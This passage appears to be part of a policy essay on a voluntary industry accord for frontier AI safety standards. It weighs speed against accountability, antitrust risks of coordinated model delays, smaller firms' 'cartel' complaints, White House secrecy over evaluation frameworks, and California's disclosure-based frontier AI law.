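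Speed is another argument for acting without the government. Frontier models change within months, and the executive order had already stalled, so the alternative in late 2026 may have been no shared standards. Critics such as Bill Gates reply that self-regulation is not enough. A voluntary scheme can also give politicians an excuse to do nothing. Trump's adviser David Sacks welcomed the accord as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility", whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Self-regulation could still lead to legislation, since the accord mentions future laws and the White House told the companies to agree on standards before it would go further. But the government has not said what would make it take that next step, which makes this outcome harder to believe in.

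AI companies face considerable public pressure to do more than make promises. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of respondents worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

Antitrust law limits what competitors can agree to without government backing. Sharing a jailbreak carries fairly little legal risk, because it helps each company fix its product without affecting prices or output. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure that its exchanges comply with the law. An agreement to delay new models is riskier, since customers could argue that competitors had conspired to restrict supply. Standards can also be misused. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held an engineering society liable after people with ties to one manufacturer used its safety code to make a rival's product look dangerous.

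Courts have shielded some self-regulation in the securities industry from antitrust suits because the SEC supervises it. That reasoning applies to FINRA but not to the Standards Authority as planned, because the plan no longer includes a federal role. Losing that role removed legal protection as well as enforcement, and could leave the authority most reluctant to ask a member to wait, which is its most important decision. Congress could solve this by passing a narrow exemption for safety agreements that a regulator supervises.

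Smaller companies have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but said the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. The three founders would decide which models count as frontier models and what tests they must pass, and Google could afford expensive tests more easily than Cohere could. Critics of the Coalition for Health AI raised much the same objection about who writes the rules.

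High thresholds would exempt most small companies, which answers part of Gomez's complaint. The working group did not expect Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, to face the first evaluations, though they could if their models became capable enough. But a safety scheme that omits capable competitors protects the public less and puts its own members at a disadvantage. Clear thresholds based on measured abilities would treat all companies alike, provided that outsiders had a say in setting them.

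A government role would not automatically make the process more open. In August 2026 the White House decided not to publish the framework it would use to vet frontier models before release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller developers were unhappy about this. Officials may have good reason to keep test questions secret, since developers could train models to pass them, but that does not justify hiding which companies the rules cover or what happens when a model fails.

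Some critics doubt that a new organisation would change much. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another body. The theory of symbolic adoption describes the same behaviour. The three companies could answer this criticism by publishing the authority's findings, including which models fail and what their developers do next.

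California's approach falls between self-regulation and government licensing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the state's frontier AI law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. This approach uses the companies' expertise without leaving verification to their competitors. However, it depends on what the law requires companies to report, and California's law did not require them to report the breach of Hugging Face.
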